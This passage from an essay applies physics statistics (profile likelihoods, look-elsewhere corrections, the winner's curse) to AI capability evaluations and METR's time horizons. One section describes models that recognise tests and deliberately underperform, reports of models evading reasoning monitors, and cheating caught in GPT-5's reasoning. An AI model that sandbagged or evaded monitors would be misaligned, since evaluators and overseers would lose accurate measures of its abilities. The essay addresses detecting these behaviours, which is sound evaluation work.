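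For a side measurement, the evaluator takes 20 other tasks that specialists got the model to pass after weeks of work. The standard setup passes 14 of them, which gives e = 0.7 with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.1. The best estimate of ability is 0.20/0.7 = 0.29. The relative error is 26% for the pass rate and 14% for the elicitation factor. The square root of the sum of their squares is 30%, so the ability is 0.29 ± 0.08.

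The profile likelihood reaches nearly the same answer without assuming that the error is symmetrical. The likelihood is

L(a, e) = (ae)¹² (1 − ae)⁴⁸ × exp[−(e − 0.7)²/(2 × 0.1²)]

For each ability, the evaluator finds the e that makes this as large as possible.

| Ability tested (a) | Best-fitting elicitation (e) | Predicted pass rate | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.77 | 12% | 4.0 |
| 0.21 | 0.74 | 16% | 1.0 |
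| 0.29 | 0.70 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.38 | 0.64 | 24% | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 27% | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 29% | 4.0 |

With e at 0.7, an ability of 0.50 would predict a pass rate of 35%, far above the 20% observed. The fit lowers e to 0.57, which reduces the predicted rate to 29% but is 1.3 standard errors below the measured value of e. Even then, t is 4.0, so 0.50 falls outside the 95% interval. The 68% interval is 0.21 to 0.38, and the 95% upper limit is about 0.45. An evaluator who treated the 0.7 as exact would have reported a limit of 0.42.

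A larger test reduces the uncertainty only up to a point. With 6,000 tasks and the same pass rate, the uncertainty would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, and nearly all of the remainder would come from the elicitation factor. The evaluator would then gain more from improving the side measurement than from adding tasks.

Without a side measurement, the constraint term disappears and the likelihood depends only on the product of ability and elicitation, ae. An ability of 1.0 with elicitation of 0.2 fits the data as well as an ability of 0.29 with elicitation of 0.7. The profile likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for every ability from 0.2 to 1.0, so the data give no upper limit on ability. They still give a lower limit of about 0.12, because elicitation cannot bring out more ability than the model has.

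Evaluators need the side measurement just as much when a model fails every task. If it fails all 60, the 95% upper limit on its pass rate is 4.9%. The limit on its ability is then 7% if the setup brings out exactly 0.7 of that ability, but 49% if the setup brings out only a tenth. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill therefore depends partly on how well the evaluator can bring out the model's ability.

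The evaluator also can't assume that the 0.7 from one set of tasks applies to another. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) advises physicists to add an *extrapolation uncertainty* when they apply a side measurement to the main one. In the example, the 20 tasks include only tasks on which specialists succeeded. The model may have abilities that no specialist has found, and poor prompts may lower its score more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Allowing another 0.1 for these possibilities widens the result to 0.29 ± 0.09, but that second 0.1 is a judgement rather than a measurement.

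METR already separates elicitation from measurement. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses the supporting software and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. This prevents METR from tuning the setup to the test tasks, but it does not provide a value for e, which would require knowing how much a far greater elicitation effort would have added.

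### Five conditions

*Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (Algeri, Aalbers and colleagues, 2019) lists five conditions that Wilks' theorem requires in most practical cases, and AI evaluations can violate each of them.

*There must be enough data.* The earlier example of five events on a background of 0.5 shows how accurate the approximation is when events are few. The likelihood ratio between the best-fitting signal and no signal is about 1,100. For a test of the no-signal hypothesis, the theorem gives a significance of √t, here √(2 ln 1,100) = 3.7 sigma, while the exact answer is 3.6. Errors of this size seldom matter, but they grow when the signal is weak and events are few.

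*The true values must lie away from the edge of their range.* A rate cannot be negative, so when there is no signal, about half of all experiments have a best-fitting rate of exactly zero, which makes t zero too. Physicists know how to correct for this simple case. The rate for a model that never shows a harmful behaviour is at the same edge, and evaluators should use the exact limits for zero events. When a setup brings out almost all of a model's ability, e is close to its upper edge. Algeri and colleagues warn that even simulation can go wrong when a nuisance parameter lies on a boundary.

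*Different parameter values must predict different data.* Ability and elicitation fail this condition when there is no side measurement.

*One hypothesis must be a special case of the other.* "No signal" is a special case of "some signal". When an evaluator compares two differently shaped curves for success against task length, neither is a special case of the other, so t does not follow the usual distribution.

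*The true model must be among those considered.* This is the hardest condition to check. Cowan and colleagues assume that a physicist's model is flexible enough to match reality at some setting of its parameters. If it isn't, they say, their method does not quantify the further systematic uncertainty that results. Physicists can make a model more flexible by adding parameters, but this somewhat reduces their ability to detect a signal.

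When the first four conditions hold well enough, Cowan and colleagues' formulas spare physicists much of the simulation they would otherwise need. To find the sensitivity of a planned experiment, physicists replace thousands of simulated datasets with one artificial dataset in which every count equals its expected value. They call it the Asimov dataset, after an Isaac Asimov story in which a single voter represents the whole electorate. Evaluators could use the same method. Someone who expects about 12 passes in 60 and elicitation of 0.7 ± 0.1 can calculate the limit of 0.45 before running the test and decide whether it would be low enough to be useful.

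### METR's time horizons

METR's *time horizon* gives these ideas a harder test, because it depends on a fitted curve and on human performance as well as on the AI system. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. In March 2026, in a research note on its own methods, METR described the suite as about 230 tasks in about 80 families, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. For each system METR fits the curve

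P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is now the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% time horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a β of 0.6. The curve then gives the model a 98% chance on a one-minute task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour one.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap that redraws task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve every time. Like clustered standard errors, this accounts for similarities between related tasks. The intervals are wide. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, apparently measured on an earlier suite of about 170 tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's creators wrote in a note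 for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval depends on the assumed curve.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well, and METR found no sign that the model had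 memorised them.

METR's note also shows that the shape of the fitted curve can affect a result. The researcher changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The curve has a success rate near 100% on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fit shallower and move the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Removing those failures lets the curve steepen and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR found that most such changes stay within its confidence intervals.

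METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated the curve's shape from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. When fitted on some task families and used to predict results on others, the new curve did better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. For several systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the revised estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals.

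The bootstrap could not have revealed this, because it fits the same kind of curve to every redrawn dataset and so repeats the misfit. Nguyen and Fithian's remedy is a more flexible curve, which physicists also use. It works only over the range the data cover, and Nguyen and Fithian caution that the curve may have new flat or steep stretches for tasks longer than 30 hours.

They also tested the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. A system tends to be either able or unable to do a task, so extra attempts provide less information than their number suggests, and one of Nguyen and Fithian's models gives them less weight.

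METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were known exactly, though it usually comes from a few people's attempts or an expert's guess. In physicists' terms, the true times are nuisance parameters, and repeated attempts by different people are the side measurement that constrains them. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the guesses within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, so these errors inflate the time horizons of the best systems.

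Wilks' theorem would not apply to the fit a physicist would think of first, which gives every task an unknown true length with its own constraint term and fits these lengths together with h and β, because the number of unknowns grows as fast as the number of tasks. METR tried a different correction. It added more noise to the times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is fragile, since adding as much noise as the data already contained could leave the horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%.

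An error that shifts all the human times in the same direction does more harm than noise, and more attempts by the same sort of people would not reveal it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including the random uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as METR's correction for noise lowers them.

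The doubling time, or how long the best systems' horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This is because an error that scales every human time equally cancels out. Suppose horizons grow from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, both horizons shrink by that factor and their ratio stays at 12. The error doesn't cancel if it depends on task length. If only the long tasks' times are too long, by a factor of 2, the true growth is from 1 hour to 6, and the doubling time becomes 4.6 months. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which is one way this could happen, and has asked METR for the data to check.

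*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its previous task suite. If the human completion times for the new tasks have the same weaknesses as the old ones, the doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour figure.

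Neither figure measures how long a task the same models could complete in an ordinary job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and estimates that the extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 and 41 times the real ones. Some of that gap may come from Naam's method, which infers the METR figures from a different capability index. But METR itself has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. These gaps are a form of what physicists treat as extrapolation uncertainty, and they are far larger than the uncertainty covered by the bootstrap interval.

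### Graders and prompts

A different AI grader or a reworded prompt can also change the score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures these effects by running every combination of grader, prompt and test item several times and splitting up the variance. In simplified form, the variance of the average score is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(graders)/M + terms for their interactions

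for N items, V prompt wordings and M graders. More items shrink only the first term and some of the interactions.

An interval that ignores differences between graders therefore becomes less likely to contain the true score as the test gets bigger. Suppose single results have a standard deviation of 50 points, and graders differ from one another by a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 items and one grader, the usual standard error is 5 points but the actual one is 5.8, so a 95% interval based on the usual figure contains the true score 91% of the time. With 10,000 items and one grader, the usual standard error falls to 0.5 points but the actual one is still 3.0, so the interval contains the true score only 25% of the time.

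Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models' answers are safe, using 141 answers and three graders. Differences between graders accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, mostly because some graders were stricter overall. The rest of that share came from disagreements over particular answers and different reactions to the prompts. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that has an answer key and needs no grader, the questions accounted for about 80% and the prompts for 2.7%. But Messing also cites research in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. An evaluator has to run a small pilot study to learn which source of variance matters.

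In the safety test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the error bars should have been two to three times as long. For the safety test, Messing projects that using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Five prompts with eight repetitions each would cost 120 times as much as the original test and reduce the error only slightly more.

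Averaging over graders doesn't remove an error they all share. If all three accept an answer that opens with a polite refusal and then gives the dangerous details, they will agree closely on the wrong score. Messing leaves the graders' accuracy to be checked against outside evidence, such as human labels. The physicists' method fits well here. Experts label a random sample of the graded answers to estimate how often the grader passes bad work and fails good work, and the evaluator fits both error rates together with the score. These rates are easier to measure than most nuisance parameters in AI evaluation.

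### When the model recognises the test

Unlike particles in a detector, an AI model may notice signs that it is in a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy set of files, and behave differently. Evaluators call it *sandbagging* when a model deliberately does worse than it could. Developers publish *system cards*, which describe a model and its test results. Cards from late 2026 include reports that models show more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, are better at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning.

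In the elicitation example, sandbagging adds another factor, s, the share of its ability that a model does not withhold when it recognises a test. The expected pass rate becomes a × e × s. With 12 passes in 60 and e at 0.7, the best estimate of ability is 0.29 if s is 1, but 0.57 if s is 0.5. The side measurement of elicitation cannot separate these cases, because the specialists' sessions were tests too. If the model deliberately failed certain tasks throughout those sessions, the comparison would have excluded those tasks.

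Evaluators can look for the effect by removing clues that reveal a test is a test and seeing whether scores change. If the model passes 12 of 60 tasks in the original form and 15 of 60 different tasks in a more realistic form, the difference is 5 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of 7.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, evaluators would need about 1,100 tasks in each form, or fewer if they ran the same tasks in both forms. Finding no change would rule out an effect only from the clues they thought to remove, and only down to the size of difference the test could detect.

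Another kind of evidence comes from a model's written reasoning. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

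Like the failed attack campaigns that Kaur describes, a review that finds nothing is informative only if it would usually have caught the problem. If a review would catch only 30% of models that sandbag, finding nothing would cut the odds of sandbagging by less than a third, and it would catch even fewer models that are better at evading monitors. Evaluators can test the review on a model trained to sandbag, as a positive control, but they then have to assume that a model that learned to sandbag by itself would leave the same traces.

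Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, so a model that breaks into a network during a test has still shown that it can. But upper limits on capability may be too low, as may those on harmful behaviour, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

### Errors without a side measurement

Physicists have no complete answer to this problem either. ATLAS acknowledged in its Higgs search that some systematic uncertainties had no side measurement. *Statistical Patterns of Theory Uncertainties* (2022) treats uncertainties from the limited precision of theoretical calculations as a separate category. These errors don't come from random sampling, so physicists who assign them a bell-shaped constraint term are relying on opinion.

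One alternative is to state a range without preferring any value inside it. *Extra doublets* (2013) uses such a scheme, called Rfit, in which a nuisance parameter can take any value between two bounds without lowering the likelihood, but cannot go outside them. Errors of this kind on the same quantity add directly, so two errors of up to 0.1 give a total of up to 0.2, whereas two independent random errors of 0.1 would combine to 0.14.

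An evaluator can treat elicitation the same way. Suppose the evaluator has no side measurement but is prepared to defend the claim that e, the fraction of the model's ability that the setup brings out, is at least 0.5. Every ability from 0.2 to 0.4 then fits the 12 passes in 60 equally well, and the 95% upper limit is 0.59, compared with 0.45 with a side measurement. The limit depends on the claimed minimum for e, but a reader who thinks 0.4 is more realistic can redo the calculation and get 0.73.

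The main errors in AI evaluation fall between these treatments as follows.

| Source of error | Available evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's mistakes | Expert labels on a random sample | Profile |
| Prompt wording | Repeated runs with other wordings | Profile or average |
| Random error in human times | Several people's attempts at the same task | Fit, with care about the number of unknowns |
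| Elicitation | Comparison with a much greater effort | Profile the measured part, bound the rest |
| Shape of a fitted curve | Predictions for tasks left out of the fit | Use a flexible curve within the data, give a range beyond them |
| Error shared by all human times | Little, unless a different group of people repeats the tasks | Bound |
| Difference between test tasks and real work | Scattered data from real use | Bound loosely or argue |
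| Sandbagging | Monitors, realistic tests, developers' assurances | Argue |

When evaluators can only argue that an error is small, and can't measure it, they can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a developer would withhold the model in the example if its ability might be as high as 0.6. With the side measurement of elicitation, the 95% limit is 0.45, which is below that threshold. But the limit rises to 0.6 if the model hid about a quarter of its ability, so anyone who relies on the lower limit needs a reason to believe that the model hid less than that.

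## How should a result be corrected when many models and hazards are tested?

The calculations so far cover one model and one ability at a time. But a company preparing a release may test several versions of a model for dozens of hazards, and a public leaderboard may rank more than a hundred systems. Suppose an evaluator tests a harmless model for 40 hazards, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The evaluator should expect two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

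Physicists face the same problem when they search for a particle without knowing its mass. The method they developed for that search suits few AI evaluations, but simpler corrections often work. Some kinds of claims may need no correction.

### Local and global significance

Theory predicted the Higgs boson but not its mass, so physicists looked for an excess of events at every mass in a range. The *local p-value* of an excess is the probability that the background alone would produce one at least as large at that mass. The *global p-value* is the probability that the background alone would produce one at least as large anywhere in the range. The *trial factor* is the global p-value divided by the local one.

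In 2012 ATLAS found an excess at about 126 GeV with a local p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.9 sigma. The global p-value, which accounts for the full search range of 110 to 600 GeV, was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1 sigma. Grosso and colleagues calculate that the ratio of the two, called the trial factor, was about 100.

A factor of 100 lowered the significance of ATLAS's result by only 0.8 sigma because the tail of the normal curve falls so steeply that far from the mean. The same factor would have reduced a three-sigma excess to 1.1 sigma, by raising its p-value from 0.00135 to 0.135.

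### Counting upcrossings

To find the global p-value of a five-sigma excess directly, physicists would have to simulate the whole search millions of times with background alone. In *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010), Gross and Vitells proposed a shortcut that needs only about 100 simulations.

For each possible mass m, the physicist tests the no-signal hypothesis with the statistic called t earlier, written here as q(m). The square root of q(m) is the local significance of an excess. The plot of q against mass is a wavy line, and an *upcrossing* of a level c is a point where the line rises through c.

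If the line is above c anywhere, it must either start above c at the lowest mass or cross c on the way up at least once. The probability of starting above c is the local p-value. The probability of at least one upcrossing cannot exceed the average number of upcrossings, ⟨N(c)⟩. Therefore

p(global) ≤ p(local) + ⟨N(c)⟩

For a five-sigma excess c is 25, and background so rarely produces upcrossings that high that 100 simulations would probably contain none. But the statistician R. B. Davies had worked out how the average number falls as the level rises. When the signal's strength is the only quantity fitted at each mass,

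⟨N(c)⟩ = ⟨N(c₀)⟩ × e^−(c − c₀)/2

The physicist can therefore count upcrossings at a low level c₀, where every simulation has several, and extrapolate to c. In one of Grosso and colleagues' examples, the search range is 50 times the width of the expected peak, and the line crosses 0.5 upwards an average of 4.6 times. For a five-sigma excess, the average is 4.6 × e^−12.25, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the local p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ gives a global p-value of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a global significance of 4.1 sigma and a trial factor of 78.

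In their example, Gross and Vitells used 100 simulations to estimate the average number of upcrossings to within 3%. They then checked the formula against about a million simulated experiments and found that it worked very well for large excesses.

The trial factor grows with the number of peak widths that fit into the range, so two physicists who fit peaks of different widths to the same data need different corrections. It also grows roughly in proportion to the local significance, because a physicist who finds a fluctuation can adjust the mass to match its position. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the ATLAS search a trial factor of about 26 instead of 100, partly because it defines the factor at three sigma. At 5.9 sigma, the factor would still be only about 50.

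The extrapolation works only if q changes smoothly with the quantity scanned. When a search consists of a few widely separated points, there are no nearby masses for the fit to adjust to, and Grosso and colleagues show that extrapolating from a level of 0.5 gives about twice the correct trial factor. Hazards such as fraud and cyberattack have no values in between, or even a natural order, so the number of upcrossings would depend on how the evaluator happened to list them.

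Some AI questions do involve a smooth scan. For example, an evaluator looking for the point in training at which an ability suddenly appears could use upcrossings if the developer had saved enough closely spaced versions of the model. But most AI comparisons are between separate models, benchmarks or hazards, and need a correction designed for separate tests.

### Corrections for separate tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 40 tests and a permitted rate of 5%, each result needs a p-value of 0.05/40 = 0.00125 or less. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 40 × 0.00125, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

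The stricter threshold makes real abilities harder to detect. A one-sided test now requires a score 3.0 standard errors above the harmless average instead of 1.645. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same ability, the evaluator needs about 2.4 times as many tasks for each hazard. That number rises slowly as more hazards are tested, and even 400 hazards would require only 3.3 times as many tasks per hazard as a single hazard.

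An evaluator who corrects for multiple tests but cannot add tasks will miss dangerous models more often. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, a harmless model passed 50% on average and a dangerous one 60%. A test at the 5% level misses the dangerous model 38% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction for 40 hazards raises that to 87%.

A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false alarms among all alarms raised. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/N, and raises an alarm for every result up to and including that position.

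Grosso and colleagues compare the two corrections in a simulated search of 50 categories of collision, ten of which contain a real signal. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/50, or 0.001. In one simulated dataset, the sixth-smallest p-value was 0.0035, which is above that threshold but below the sixth Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.006. The table gives averages over 3,000 datasets.

| Correction | Real signals found, out of 10 | Chance of any false alarm | Average share of alarms that are false |
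|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 85% | 20% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.9 | 22% | 4% |
| Bonferroni | 3.4 | 4% | 1% |

Grosso and colleagues recommend the false discovery rate for screening and a Bonferroni-style standard for announcing a discovery. An evaluator choosing which of 40 hazards to examine further may reasonably use no correction if follow-up on fresh tasks takes little effort.

Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee holds when tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, as they might if one over-strict grader scored every hazard. For other kinds of dependence, a stricter version preserves the guarantee by dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, where N is the number of tests. With 50 tests, the thresholds are divided by 4.5, which removes much of the procedure's advantage over Bonferroni.

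The simplest solution is to test fewer things. If a theory predicts how often a particle decays in each possible way, physicists combine all the decays into one test, which needs no correction for multiple testing. An evaluator can likewise name one comparison in advance, such as the new model against its predecessor on the average of five benchmarks. The report can still include the other results as leads for further work.

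### Comparing many models

A leaderboard of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons, so there are many chances to find a difference that is only luck. These comparisons aren't independent, because a lucky score for one model helps it against all nine others. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared to differ at the 5% level in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for six independent tests. The Bonferroni correction reduced the 19% to 4%.

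Mandujano Reyes also compared the real answers of six small open models to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three was so close to the threshold that it was not significant under another reasonable analysis of the same answers, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

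Instead of correcting 45 p-values, an evaluator can work out how large the largest difference would be by chance. If the models are equally good at every question, their names are interchangeable, so the evaluator can shuffle them:

1. For each question, deal the models' scores out again at random among the models.
2. Calculate every model's new average and record the largest difference between any two.
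3. Repeat this several thousand times.

The global p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest difference is at least as big as the one in the real data. Hard questions stay hard in every shuffle, so the method accounts for models tending to fail the same ones. If questions come in families, the evaluator should keep each model's scores for a family together when shuffling.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the look-elsewhere effect to simulating one procedure and carrying out another. A physicist who reports the largest excess in a range must compare it with the largest excess in each simulated range. Shuffling works because it likewise compares the largest gap on a leaderboard with the largest gap in each shuffle.

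Suppose ten models of equal ability answer 500 questions with 70% accuracy, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions. For a pair chosen in advance, a difference of 4.0 points is significant at the 5% level. For the largest of the 45 pairwise differences, shuffling would raise the threshold to about 6.5 points and Bonferroni to 6.7, so shuffling helps very little here. It helps much more when the tests nearly duplicate one another, such as when an evaluator compares two models using 20 similar scoring rules on the same answers. Bonferroni would correct for 20 tests, although the evaluator has in effect made only one or two.

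A small p-value from shuffling all ten models shows that they are not all equally good, but one very weak model could be the reason. To say which pairs differ, the evaluator still needs to correct the individual comparisons.

Shuffling also can't reproduce what would happen if a model lacked an ability. Physicists can simulate that kind of null hypothesis even for very large searches. Those on the CDF experiment, at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, searched 5,036 mass distributions for peaks and calculated a global p-value by repeating the entire search on simulated background. An evaluator can simulate guessing on a multiple-choice test, but nobody has a reliable simulation of how a model with no hacking skill would behave across 40 open-ended tasks, or of how often a grader would pass its failures by mistake.

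An older or weaker model can replace the missing simulation if it lacks the ability and the tasks and graders work the same way for it as for the models being tested. Without such a model, the Bonferroni correction still works on the separate p-values, but calculating those p-values also requires knowing how often an incapable model would pass.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest of several scores also tends to overstate the winning model's accuracy, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*. The ten equal models in the earlier example each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points. If their errors are instead independent and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 73.2%.

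The effect is smaller when the models answer the same questions, because their scores then share much of the same chance variation. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 3.2 points to 2.2. Anthropic reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models, which would give an excess of 2.6 to 1.7 points.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse for 173 systems on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two systems tied for first at 79.2%, which the researchers estimate is 0.9 points too high. The bias is smaller than in the example with ten models because most of the 173 systems are too far behind to win by luck. The leaders' errors are also probably closely related, since both systems use the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software around it.

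Even 0.9 points is large compared with the usual gap between a new top score and the previous one. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also estimated the plausible ranks each system might have had with other tasks. These ranks overlapped at the top for 13 systems with 80% intervals and for 29 systems with 99% intervals.

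They first draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and find the winner on that sample. They then subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample, which shows how much luck helped it win. They average this difference over 5,000 samples and multiply by √(268/500), because luck matters less in the full test. Samples of 500 would be too large, because the gaps between the leaders' scores are themselves partly luck, and the smaller samples vary enough to outweigh those gaps.

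Xu and colleagues checked the correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing a winner on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's original score was wrong by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.7. On the full benchmarks, the estimated excess in the winner's score ranged from 0.09 points to 3.86, with the largest on an instruction-following test of 50 tasks. If nothing else changes, halving the excess takes four times as many tasks.

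An evaluator with enough tasks can avoid the problem by choosing the best model on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. This works equally well for choosing the best of ten prompts. METR gets the same protection by setting up its software on separate development tasks.

### Clearing a model of many hazards

Physicists correct a discovery for the number of masses they searched, but they don't apply this correction to upper limits. When they set a limit, they try to reject the hypothesis that the particle exists at a particular mass. Lockhart (2010), in *Note on Look Elsewhere Effect in Exclusion Testing*, concludes that the trial factor for such tests is at most the largest number of the tested hypotheses that can be true at once.

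A particle has only one mass, so k is 1. If its mass is 130 GeV, a physicist who excludes it at 200 GeV is right. The only possible false exclusion is at 130 GeV, and a physicist testing at the 5% level will make that mistake at most 5% of the time, however many other masses are tested.

A model may be dangerous in biology, fraud and cyberattack at once, so if an evaluator tests for 40 hazards, all 40 could be present. If the model is exactly at the safety threshold for every hazard, each test has up to a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that the hazard is below its threshold. At 5%, the evaluator would make two such errors on average, and at least one 87% of the time if the tests are independent.

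Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once, Bonferroni's and Simes's. For 40 hazards, Bonferroni's requires 99.875% confidence for each claim instead of 95%. To exclude a rate of 1%, the evaluator then needs 666 trials of each hazard in which the behaviour never appears, instead of 299. Simes's compares the sorted p-values with the same rising thresholds as Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. In its basic form, however, it can show only that at least one hazard's rate is below its limit, so the other 39 may still exceed theirs.

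The evaluator can avoid the correction by making a single joint claim. Suppose the evaluator will announce that all 40 hazards are below their thresholds if every test passes at the 5% level, and will otherwise clear the model of nothing. The proof that this is enough is short:

1. If the announcement would be false, at least one hazard is at or above its threshold. Pick one such hazard.
2. The evaluator cannot make the announcement unless the test for that hazard passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.
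3. Requiring the other 39 tests to pass as well can only lower that probability.

The chance of a false announcement is therefore at most 5%, however many hazards are tested and whether or not the tests are independent. Each test must still be valid on its own, with enough trials and adequate elicitation.

The 5% guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator makes separate claims after a failure, such as announcing that the model is safe in the other 37 areas when three tests fail. This is because the evaluator would have published some list of cleared hazards whatever the results. An evaluator who might publish such a list should use the stricter threshold for each hazard from the start.

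A model that is safe in every area may also fail to earn the joint claim. In the earlier example, 473 trials with one occurrence allowed gave a model with a true rate of 0.1% a 92% chance of showing that its rate was below 1%. Its chance of passing 40 such independent tests is 0.92⁴⁰, or less than 4%. Allowing four occurrences in about 910 trials of each hazard would raise that chance to about 90%. Avoiding the correction therefore saves little testing if the evaluator wants safe models to pass.

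### How far "elsewhere" extends

Correcting for multiple tests requires counting them, and physicists do not always agree on what to include. ATLAS searched for the Higgs boson up to 600 GeV, whereas for CMS, the other experiment that announced the discovery, Grosso and colleagues give a trial factor of only about 12, over a range from 110 to 145 GeV.

An earlier accelerator had already excluded masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence, so a physicist could argue for leaving those masses out of the count. Grosso and colleagues would include them, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. By the same reasoning, a test with another prompt, benchmark or version of the model belongs in an evaluator's count if a striking result from it would have gone into the announcement.

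The number of tests to correct for also depends on whose perspective is taken. Grosso and colleagues imagine a graduate student who considers one analysis, the leader of an experiment who considers hundreds, and the director of a laboratory who considers several experiments. An excess that excites the student may be one the director expects to see somewhere by chance. In practice, physicists correct only for their own analysis and still apply the five-sigma threshold to the local significance. Grosso and colleagues want them to apply it to the global significance instead. With a trial factor of 12, a discovery would then need a local significance of about 5.5 sigma.

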